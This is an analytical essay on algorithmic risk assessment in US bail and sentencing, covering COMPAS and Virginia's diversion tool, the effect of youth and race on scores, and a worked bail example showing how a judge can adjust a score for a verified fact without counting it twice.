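### Youth raises risk and lowers blame

The conflict between desert and risk is sharpest for young defendants. American law often holds them less responsible because they are more impulsive and easily led. The US Supreme Court relied on such reasons when it banned the death penalty (*Roper v. Simmons*, 2005) and mandatory life sentences without parole (*Miller v. Alabama*, 2012) for crimes committed by people under 18. Some states also have more lenient rules for adults under 21 or 25. But people who are impulsive and easily led also tend to commit more crimes, so the traits that reduce a young defendant's blame also raise his risk score.

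Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, measured how much age matters in the COMPAS score for violence. The formula is secret, so they tried to reproduce the scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County from other records. Age alone explained 57% of the variation in the scores. The current charge, juvenile record, prior arrests and prior incarceration together explained only about 20%. On average, eighteen-year-olds scored twice as high as forty-year-olds.

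The 57% means that guessing each defendant's score from the average for their age gives squared errors 57% smaller than guessing the overall average for everybody. It doesn't mean that age supplies 57% of any one person's score. Some of the link between age and score may reflect facts that vary with age and were missing from the data, such as employment, but a nineteen-year-old gets the high score either way. Age matters less in the COMPAS score for general reoffending, where it explains 27% of the variation.

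Other tools also give age a lot of weight. Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders added 13 points for being under 30, but only 9 for having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult. On those two items, a 22-year-old man who has never been incarcerated would get more points than a 45-year-old man who has been incarcerated six times as an adult. The older man would also get points for his convictions, so his total could still be higher, but a judge who sees only the totals can't tell how much of each comes from age and how much from criminal record.

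Whether youth should count for or against a defendant depends on the purposes of the sentence. A judge who sentences only according to what the defendant deserves has no reason to add time for youth. A judge who also considers risk might reasonably decide that a young defendant's susceptibility to peer pressure makes him somewhat more dangerous, but that supervision can deal with it and that his immaturity calls for leniency. Courts have not settled on an answer. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies. Older offenders got longer sentences in 40% of them, and younger offenders did in 57%.

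Being young should never count as a sign of bad character, however. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, Stevenson has said that people are getting a "very stigmatic label" largely because they are 19. Suppose a judge would give a forty-year-old three years for an offence. For a nineteen-year-old, the judge takes off six months for reduced blame and adds six for increased risk, so the sentence is still three years. But if the judge also takes "high risk of violence" to mean that the defendant is vicious, and adds another six months for that, the defendant serves three and a half years. His youth has then raised the sentence twice, and only the increase for risk has any justification.

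Stevenson and Slobogin compare this mistake to one in *Huckaby*, a Florida murder case. The trial judge accepted that the defendant's serious mental illness reduced his blame, but sentenced him to death partly because the killing was especially cruel. The Florida Supreme Court reversed the sentence because, as far as the record showed, the cruelty was a direct result of the illness.

If the formula is public, the judge or the defence can check for this problem by recalculating the score as if the defendant were forty with the same record. If the score falls from high to low, the original high score is mostly due to his age. The judge may still count it as evidence of risk, but not as evidence that he is a worse person than others convicted of the same offence. Nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS can do this calculation for its scores.

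It would also be a mistake to assume that the young man's score must be too high. Palo Alto University's *PCRA Overestimates Recidivism Older Offenders Underestimates Younger Offenders* summarises research in which the PCRA underestimated the risk of younger people. Federal probation officers use this tool to plan supervision after conviction, and it does not inform federal sentences.

Even an accurate risk score for a 20-year-old is weak support for a very long sentence. A judge who adds five years to his five-year sentence would be holding him from age 25 to 30 because of a forecast made when he was 20. In the Broward data, the average score fell most steeply between the ages of 18 and 30. That finding comes from comparing people of different ages, not from following individuals over time, but it fits the familiar observation that many young offenders grow out of crime.

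### How Virginia's judges used a tool for diversion

Virginia tested the idea that judges should use risk assessment only to reduce sentences. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it aimed to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, quotes the Model Penal Code as calling Virginia "the leading innovator among American states" in using risk assessment for this purpose.

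The sentencing commission used the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders to build a points scale to predict whether someone would be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. In July 2002 it introduced the scale across the state for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines recommended jail or prison. The commission set the cut-off to pick out the 25% with the lowest risk. If a defendant scored below it, a probation officer or prosecutor ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front sheet of the guidelines. The alternative could be probation, or a short jail term instead of prison. The recommended sentence didn't change for anyone above the cut-off.

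Judges diverted only 44% of the people for whom the tool recommended diversion, but they also diverted 16% of those for whom it didn't. *Judging Risk*, a later article on the same courts, found a similar rate in 2016, when 42% of low-risk defendants received an alternative sentence. Most of these cases end in guilty pleas, often with an agreed sentence, so prosecutors effectively made some of these decisions.

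The box still had an effect. Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below the cut-off with people who scored just above it. The two groups were nearly identical apart from the box, but the higher-scoring group was 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published study gives the difference in sentence length as about 1.75 months, on an average sentence of around 11 months.

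The researchers compared the change in sentences for eligible defendants when the tool arrived with the change for defendants who weren't eligible. They found no detectable change overall in how many people went to jail or prison, or for how long. But sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. They rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest, apparently because judges and prosecutors took an empty box as a sign of higher risk.

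This is a serious practical problem for the view that risk should only shorten sentences. Virginia's rule gave nobody a reason to punish Ben more, but once Adam's form had a tick on it, the lack of one on Ben's looked like a mark against him. A legislature that wants to protect people like Ben would need to check how sentences change for those who miss the cut-off, as well as how many people the rule diverts.

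The opposite happened with a separate tool for sex offenders. A high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score did not reduce it. Yet for people convicted of rape, the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, as a recommendation of release may have done in Kentucky. They report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, but for that offence the risk score also fed into the calculation of the recommended sentence.

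Pennsylvania's sentencing commission went further to stop its tool from lengthening sentences. The legislature had ordered a risk tool for sentencing in 2010. Pruss wrote in 2023 that the tool is meant to find people suited to alternative sentences, and that it uses facts such as age and prior convictions to estimate the chance of a new conviction within three years of release from prison. The commission "expressly disavows" using it to increase punishment and withholds the score from judges. They may see a request for more information, which can mean either low or high risk, but several judges told Pruss they could work out which. A request about a 50-year-old with a clean record must mean low risk, for example, while one about a 21-year-old with four convictions probably means high risk.

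### Did Virginia get less crime for the same amount of prison?

Moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people did not reduce crime in Virginia, though in theory it should do so without locking up any more people. In the appendix's estimates, felony convictions within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points. That rise could be due to chance, but the margin of error allows for a fall of at most about 0.3 points. Stevenson (2024) wrote that the published study could reject "even small declines in recidivism".

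Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that prison cancelled out the benefit by making high-risk people more likely to reoffend. Going to jail or prison reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. A more likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the tool predicted poorly. Its AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, and a machine-learning model that they trained on more information reached only 0.591. Almost everyone whom officers assessed had committed a similar, fairly minor felony, which makes it hard for any formula to tell them apart.

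This is evidence against lengthening sentences based on a score like Virginia's, even if public safety can justify extra time. It is weaker evidence against doing so with a tool that covers a wider mix of offenders, whose risks would differ more.

### Race and the tool

Virginia's tool did not use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Prior incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores. A later version of the tool left out employment and marital status, which are the kind of facts Starr objects to, and Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this changed racial gaps in sentencing. Starr's objection may still be right, since a sentence can rest on an unfair reason even when removing that reason makes little difference on average.

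They also didn't find that introducing the tool had widened the racial gap across the state, although they couldn't rule out an increase of up to 12% in the sentences of Black defendants compared with white ones. The gap did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool, where sentences rose by about 17% for Black defendants relative to white ones. Both the scores and the judges contributed to this. Across the state, Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same judge, score and recommended sentence. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a similar study by a researcher named Ho, in which judges were less willing to follow a recommendation of probation when the low-risk defendant was Black.

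### Were the judges wrong to spare the young?

After the tool was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed the tool completely, the chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 points and sentences by roughly half. Simulations in the *Online Appendix* put the rise in incarceration between 8 and 16 points, depending on the assumptions about the sentences judges would have given. Judges therefore prevented most of the increase by overriding the tool.

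If judges had strictly followed the risk scores, incarceration would have fallen overall, but Stevenson and Doleac (2024) count longer sentences for young defendants among the drawbacks.

Stevenson and Doleac think the judges who overrode the scores of young defendants probably knew about the risk and cared about something else as well. They think it less likely that the judges felt sorry for nineteen-year-olds and didn't realise how often they reoffend. Defendants under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older people with the same score and recommended sentence before the same judge. This gap hardly changed when the researchers accounted for a better estimate of risk from their own model, though it should have shrunk if judges had been picking out young people who were safer than their scores. The judges were also more lenient than the score implied towards women and the unemployed,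 for whom they may have felt sympathy.

The sentencing records can't show what any judge believed, and the researchers' model was only slightly better than the state's, so judges could easily have noticed things it didn't include. A direct test would be to have judges estimate each defendant's risk before choosing a sentence. Still, the leniency fits a long legal tradition, and judges don't need a formula to see that a defendant is young. If the leniency was deliberate, a study that counts every short sentence for a high-risk defendant as a failed prediction will make judges look worse at predicting risk than they are.

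The same defence is harder to make at bail. Stevenson and Doleac expect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail teenagers, but bail judges aren't allowed to punish anyone, so a young defendant's reduced blame can't be the reason for releasing him. The judge could instead point to the harm that jail might do to his schooling or first job. At sentencing, reduced blame is a good reason for a shorter term, and the judge can give it openly while accepting that the score is probably right about the risk.

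## How should the judge weigh the score against their own assessment?

A bail judge can't release a defendant with a high score on the ground that he is less to blame. The judge has to doubt the probability behind the score, deny that this probability justifies jail, or reject the action that the local grid attaches to the score. Views on how far judges should defer to the score range from following it almost always to ignoring it.

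### Follow it unless a decisive fact appears

The case for near-automatic deference rests on judges' track record. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in one city made worse decisions than the tool, and more experience doesn't seem to fix this. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) looks at the 25 New York City judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each, and estimates that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes. It tests whether accurate predictions of missed hearings could explain each judge's releases, allowing for any private information and for deliberate strictness or leniency based on the defendant's race, age or type of charge. The judges whose releases could not be explained this way reacted too little to differences in risk, so they treated people who were likely to miss court too much like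 people who were not.

On this view, a judge should depart from the score only for something like Meehl's broken leg. That rule excludes many useful facts because they aren't decisive. For example, it would exclude a confirmed job that lowers a defendant's chance of a new arrest from 30% to 18%, even though the difference matters to a judge who would detain at 25%. The rule also doesn't correct a grid that is too harsh, as the one in Dane County seems to have been.

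Someone defending the rule can reply that it only has to work better than the alternative. Judges who are free to weigh every moderately useful fact will also weigh useless ones, and could end up doing worse than judges who ignore both kinds. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who worried about out-of-state addresses, fit this description. I think this is a good reason to restrict which facts count, but not to exclude a fact that someone has verified and that is known to predict the outcome. The argument also doesn't address the problem of harsh grids.

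### Treat it as one piece of evidence

Most courts would probably give this answer, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court gave a version of it in Loomis's case. It is hard to object to in principle, because the judge has information that the tool doesn't use, and courts weigh nearly all other evidence against whatever else they have heard.

But treating the score as one piece of evidence doesn't tell the judge how much it should count. Judges who cite scores only when it suits them, as Esthappan found some did, can still claim to have followed this approach. It also encourages judges to treat the score and the criminal record as separate evidence, when the score is largely a summary of the record.

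A fixed order of reasoning would answer much of this objection. The judge could start from the rate of the predicted outcome among past defendants with the same score, then move away from it only because of facts that the score leaves out. The score would then have the same role whether or not it supported the decision the judge preferred.

### Let it lower severity but never raise it

The view that a score should only ever reduce severity can apply to both bail and sentencing, and it has some official support. The revised Model Penal Code endorses using risk tools to divert people to shorter prison terms or to the community (Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin, 2019, *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*).

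Unfortunately, a judge who learns which defendants are low-risk also learns that the rest are riskier than average. If 20% of a county's defendants have a new arrest before trial, and the rate is 10% among the half with low scores, it must be 30% among the other half. A judge can't easily forget that a defendant without a low score belongs to the riskier half. In Virginia, sentences rose for the people with the highest predicted risk, although the tool's only official function was to recommend leniency for others.

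The rule is more workable if it limits what the judge does rather than what the judge believes. A bail judge can accept the 30%, use it to choose between text reminders and weekly check-ins, and still refuse to jail anyone on the score alone. At sentencing, it is harder to tell whether a judge has followed the rule, because a three-year term can include an extra six months for risk without showing it.

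### Disregard it

In June 2019, 18 researchers wrote to an Illinois Supreme Court commission that was considering pretrial reform. In *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), they argued that the tools' problems could not be fixed and that courts should turn to other reforms. They objected that arrest and conviction records reflect unequal policing, that the tools define failure too broadly, and that pretrial violence is too rare to predict well. In the data behind the PSA, 92% of the people flagged for violence had no arrest for a violent crime.

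The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) lists the rates behind several tools' labels. In Kentucky, 26.3% of people in the PSA's highest category had a new arrest and 32.1% missed court, so even with the worst label, each outcome was less likely than not. The institute also notes that people who miss court have rarely fled. Only 3% of people released on felony charges fail to appear and are still missing a year later.

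These are strong arguments against the word "high" and against jailing people because of it, but weaker ones against using the number. Barabas and colleagues claim that current tools can't distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. Yet in their data, 8% of people with the PSA's violence flag had a violent arrest, compared with 2% of people without it, a fourfold difference. Desmarais and colleagues reply that judges without a tool rely on the same criminal history, often deciding very quickly and with little input from the defence. They also say the PSA doesn't rely on arrest records, but this is only partly reassuring because the PSA counts pending charges, which no court has tested yet.

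Critics can answer that they want more than just removing risk scores. In *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil rights groups, calls for ending secured money bail, releasing most accused people, and allowing detention only as a last resort after a thorough hearing in which both sides can argue. In a court like that, detention would depend on evidence of a particular danger, and a general score would add little. But a judge who has five minutes and a short file can't create such a hearing by ignoring the score, and would be left with only the criminal record and a first impression.

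### Counting the same fact twice

Whatever weight a judge gives the score, it is a mistake to adjust for a fact the score already includes. Suppose an earlier missed hearing doubles the odds that a defendant will miss court, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If his risk was 10%, or odds of 0.11, the tool raises it to 18%. The judge then sees the missed hearing in the file and doubles the odds again. This raises the judge's estimate to 31%, even though the judge has no new information about the defendant.

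A RAND study suggests that this kind of overweighting is common (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*). When a tool recommended release, about 15% of the judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from it often did so because they penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more heavily than the tool did.

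The judges who followed the tool most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. The comparison assumes that both groups of judges saw similar defendants, which isn't guaranteed, because the area a judge represented helped predict how often the judge followed the tool. Still, if detaining more defendants had prevented much crime, the stricter judges' defendants should have reoffended at least somewhat less.

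Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) analysed 251,917 New York City bail decisions from 2021 to 2023 in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*. The city's tool scores people from 0 to 25, with higher scores for those more likely to come to court. It doesn't predict crime, because New York law doesn't let judges set bail or detain people to protect public safety. The table shows how often judges departed from its recommendations in each direction.

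| Charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance, judge was harsher | Tool recommended against it, judge granted it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 70% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 49% | 11% |
| Misdemeanor | 17% | 25% |

Lenient overrides were much more common in the Bronx, where judges granted release on recognizance in about a third of the nonviolent felony cases and half of the misdemeanor cases in which the tool advised against it.

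When the tool recommended release, judges were less likely to agree if the person had earlier warrants, a recent conviction, a pending case or no current address, all of which the tool had already counted. For people with borderline scores, the tool also requires a better score to recommend release if the charge is a violent felony. That requirement was a concession to what judges would want. People released on violent felony charges in New York are more likely than others to return to court, so a judge who treats the charge as a further sign that someone won't return is adjusting for it a second time, and in the wrong direction.

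Some of this may not be double counting. The tool recommends release for everyone who scores 19 or more, though their risks differ. A judge who hesitates over someone with an old warrant may have noticed that the person's score is near the bottom of that range. That can't explain everything, because judges released on recognizance only 39% of people charged with violent felonies who had a perfect 25, a score at which 96% of people attend every hearing. The court data also don't show whether judges looked at the tool. Those who didn't may have given warrants too much weight, but they weren't counting them twice.

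The overweighting affected Black defendants more than white defendants. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release on recognizance, judges granted it to 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 9 when Goh and colleagues adjusted for criminal history, housing and other differences. So part of the gap came from judges penalising facts that the tool had already used, which were more common among Black defendants.

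### A procedure for one bail case

The following procedure is meant to let a judge use real private information without counting the record twice.

1. Write down a provisional decision, with reasons, before looking at the score.
2. Decide whether the disagreement is about the probability, the detention threshold or the local rule.
3. Check the entries behind the score and find out what event it predicts.
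4. Name the fact behind the milder view.
5. Ask whether the tool already counts that fact, whether anyone has verified it, and whether it predicts the event.
6. Revise the probability.
7. Compare it with the detention threshold.
8. Look for a milder condition that would deal with the risk.
9. Record the reasons.

Police have arrested Hale, a hypothetical defendant, for stealing tools from parked vans. In his county, 30% of the people released with his score are arrested again before trial, and the grid recommends cash bail that he can't pay. Before opening the report, the judge writes "release with reminders, maybe 15%" and a brief reason.

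Writing the note before reading the score protects the judge from anchoring. A judge who reads the score first may never find out what they would have thought without it. But people don't like to reverse themselves, so the note could become an anchor too. It should therefore stay private and provisional. It also has to be short, because New York's judges made about 84,000 of these decisions a year and wouldn't have time to write at length each time.

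The judge then opens the report and works out what the disagreement is about. If the judge would release Hale even at 30%, there is no need to argue about his job or his family, and the judge can go straight to choosing conditions. Here, though, the judge would detain at 25%, so the probability matters. (Many people would set a much higher threshold for theft.)

The judge should check the entries before adjusting the score, because refining a score based on a clerk's error is pointless. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment* says that anyone can inspect, challenge and correct the assessment in an individual case, and this should be true everywhere. The judge also needs to know where the 30% comes from. In Kentucky, a score in the PSA's highest category for new arrests meant a 26.3% chance, but the Calaveras grid puts it at 53%. Desmarais and colleagues defend the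 tools as measures of relative risk, which rank people from low to high. That may be enough for some purposes, but the judge can't tell from a ranking alone whether Hale's chance is 30% or 15%.

Next, the judge has to say what makes Hale safer than other people with his score. This is harder than it sounds. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues could reproduce most magistrates' decisions with a handful of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts. A judge who reasons like that and disagrees with a score is probably giving familiar facts different weights, not adding new ones. Hale's judge has four reasons:

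| Reason | Does the tool count it? | Verified? | Should it change the probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time job for five months | no | yes, the employer confirmed it by phone | yes, if people with jobs have fewer new arrests than others with the same score |
| No violent convictions | yes | yes | no |
| He seemed sorry | no | no | no |
| The charge is minor | no | yes | not without evidence that it predicts fewer new arrests |

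All four might have felt equally persuasive before the judge wrote them down, but only the job is a good candidate.

### How much should the job count?

Suppose the county has records on 1,000 people whom judges released with the same score as Hale. Police arrested 300 of them again, and 60 of those 300 had a confirmed job. Of the 700 with no new arrest, 280 had a confirmed job.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total | Share with a new arrest |
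|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed job | 60 | 280 | 340 | 18% |
| No confirmed job | 240 | 420 | 660 | 36% |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

The judge can get the 18% without the full table. A 30% chance is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A confirmed job was half as common among people with a new arrest (20%) as among the rest (40%), so the judge multiplies the odds by a half:

0.429 × 0.5 = 0.214

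Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of about 18% (0.214/1.214). That is below the judge's threshold, so the job justifies releasing Hale.

Hale's lack of violent convictions doesn't change the estimate, because the tool already took it into account when it placed him in the 30% group. Halving the odds again for it would be the same mistake as counting a warrant twice, and would lower the estimate to about 10%. The judge can still adjust for a detail that the tool records too crudely, such as several convictions from a single fight.

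If having a job lowers the estimate, not having one must raise it. In the table, the risk for people without a confirmed job is 36%. A judge may decide that it is unfair to treat someone more harshly for being out of work, and I have some sympathy with that, but this concern about fairness doesn't change the probability.

The judge should also be careful about adding up several favourable facts. People with steady jobs are more likely to have stable homes, so a stable home may add little information once the judge has accounted for the job. If a stable home, taken alone, also halves the odds, halving them twice would put Hale's risk at about 10%, which may be too low.

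### Where could the judge get the ratio?

A judge can't work out the ratio from experience, but a pretrial agency could calculate it from its records. According to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, two research teams searched data on more than 1.6 million arrests for the best predictors of court attendance. A county with far fewer cases could still count how many people had confirmed jobs among those who were arrested again and those who weren't. It should do this separately for each score, because people with jobs may have better scores in the first place. A single ratio for all defendants would count part of that difference twice, once in the score and again in the ratio.

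The result would often be rough. If only 100 people had Hale's score instead of 1,000, and the proportions were the same, the usual margin of error on the ratio would allow a risk anywhere from about 9% to 32%. The records also cover only people judges released, who may differ from those in jail.

If there are no figures, the judge can ask how strong the fact would have to be to change the decision. To lower Hale's risk from 30% to 25%, having a job would have to be no more than about 78% as common among people with a new arrest as among people without one. A judge might reasonably believe that without a study. Lowering his risk to 10% would require a job to be only about a quarter as common, and the judge should want much better evidence before assuming that.

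Judges' intuition can be wrong about whether a charge makes someone more or less likely to attend court, as New York shows. Goh and colleagues cite a study of 2022 cases in which people charged with felony weapons offences were more likely than others to attend, while people charged with property crimes such as burglary and petty theft were less likely. The tool doesn't use these types of charge, so they give judges extra information. But when the tool recommended release on recognizance in violent felony cases, judges granted it in only 11% of firearm and weapons cases, compared with 48% of assault cases. They may have been thinking about public safety, although the law required them to consider attendance.

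### Conditions and reasons

A judge who decides that an 18% risk doesn't justify jail still has to decide whether to add conditions. Any conditions should match what the judge is worried might happen. Text reminders, help with transport and flexible scheduling can get people to court, while curfews and stay-away orders are meant to keep others safe.

Adding conditions can do harm, because breaking one can put someone back in jail. The Pretrial Justice Institute also reports that there is little evidence that supervision improves attendance or safety, that research shows electronic monitoring and drug testing don't work, and that no study connects particular conditions to particular scores. For Hale, the judge might order only reminders.

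The judge can then briefly record the score and what it predicts, the confirmed job, the revised estimate of roughly 18%, and the reason for choosing reminders over cash bail. Writing this down before anyone knows how the case turns out keeps the judge from inventing better reasons later. If Hale is arrested again, people can check whether the decision was sensible given what the judge knew at the time.

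Much of this also applies to sentencing, but there the judge should start with a provisional sentence based on the offence and the defendant's culpability. The judge should then use the risk estimate to adjust only the part of the sentence that depends on future risk. Sentencing guidelines often already raise the penalty for earlier convictions, so a judge who raises it again because of a score built largely from those convictions may be counting them twice.

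### The same test for lenient reasons

The RAND and New York studies are mostly about judges who were harsher than the tool, but a lenient judge can make the same mistakes. "She has never missed court" isn't a reason to go below the PSA's missed-court score, because the score already reflects it. "He comes from a good family" may be new information, but the judge would need to know what "good" means here and whether it predicts anything.

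The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment*, an article that promotes a new tool, lists stable housing, substance use, mental health needs and employment as factors that judges often consider but current tools often leave out. A lenient judge might well find a good reason among them, but so might a prosecutor who wants detention. A judge who counts Hale's job must also count any facts that raise his risk. If a recent, verified threat doubled his odds of a new arrest, and the threat was unrelated to his having a job, the two facts would cancel out and his risk would be 30% again.

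The article also says that tools based mainly on criminal history overstate the risk posed by women, especially for violent crime. A woman's sex could therefore pass every test so far, because it is verified, predictive and missing from the score. But whether a judge may use it is a legal question, which the court in Loomis's case left partly open.

### What can a court do?

Telling judges to consider a tool does little by itself to change their decisions. After Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

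A court could start improving its decisions by logging overrides. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a guide from a task force led by a former chief justice of Texas, says agencies should document every override and the reason for it, and publish how often overrides happen and why. The log should cover both harsh and lenient overrides, so that judges can't avoid the paperwork by choosing jail.

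Such a log could eventually provide the ratios that judges need, but one judge's record would be too small. If police arrest 10 of the 50 people whom a judge released against the tool's advice, the rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. If a court combined all its judges' overrides, it might have hundreds of cases in which the reason was a confirmed job, and could compare these people with others who had the same score but no job.

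Courts could also tell judges how their cases turned out. Goh and colleagues recommend training and regular follow-up information. In Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds*, Michael Rempel adds that judges should have "a chance to have their questions answered". Feedback has some indirect support, since the online volunteers who matched COMPAS's accuracy had received it. But a bail judge would wait months to learn the outcome, and a report that listed only new arrests would probably make judges harsher. Reports should also show how many released people stayed out of trouble, and what happened when other judges released people like those this judge jailed.

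Showing judges probabilities instead of labels would also help. Barabas and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Krauss, Cook and Klapatch on decisions about confining sex offenders. Participants who saw the label "moderate-high" predicted a reoffending rate more than twice the true one.

A probability can also mislead if nobody has checked it against local outcomes. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* reports that in Chicago, fewer than 1% of people flagged for violence faced a new violent charge while on release. The judges' training materials had given a rate more than ten times higher, so a judge who trusted them would have greatly overestimated the danger.

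Redesigning the report can also increase judges' use of its recommendation and so reduce detention, according to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural science firm that worked on New York's new assessment. However, in violent felony cases, the share of release recommendations that judges followed fell from 44% in early 2020 to 30% in 2021–2023, after the city had introduced the new version. The pandemic and a new bail law came at around the same time, so the drop doesn't show that the redesign failed, but the redesign evidently wasn't enough to make most judges follow the tool.

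Outside review can catch problems that judges can't see from the bench. The Council on Criminal Justice classes tools that influence bail or sentencing as "substantial risk". It wants experts independent of both the vendor and the agency to test these tools, with a full reassessment every year, and it advises agencies to avoid using one if the expected benefits are low. Those rules might well have exposed the Dutch software errors years earlier. But the council published them only in March 2026, with case studies to follow, so we don't yet know how well they work.

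Very little of this has been tested in courts. Imai and colleagues randomised whether Utah judges received the PSA, which measures the effect of providing a score but not how best to use one. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, notes that earlier research varied whether people saw an algorithm's output or how prominent it was. None of the studies discussed here tested whether override logs, regular reports to judges or a provisional note improve bail decisions.

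A court could fairly easily test whether it helps for judges to write down their view before seeing the score. For six months, it could randomly choose the shifts on which judges do this, then compare release rates, missed hearings and new arrests with those from the other shifts. It could count everyone who came before the judges, including the people they jailed, so that strict judges didn't look accurate just because their mistakes went unseen.
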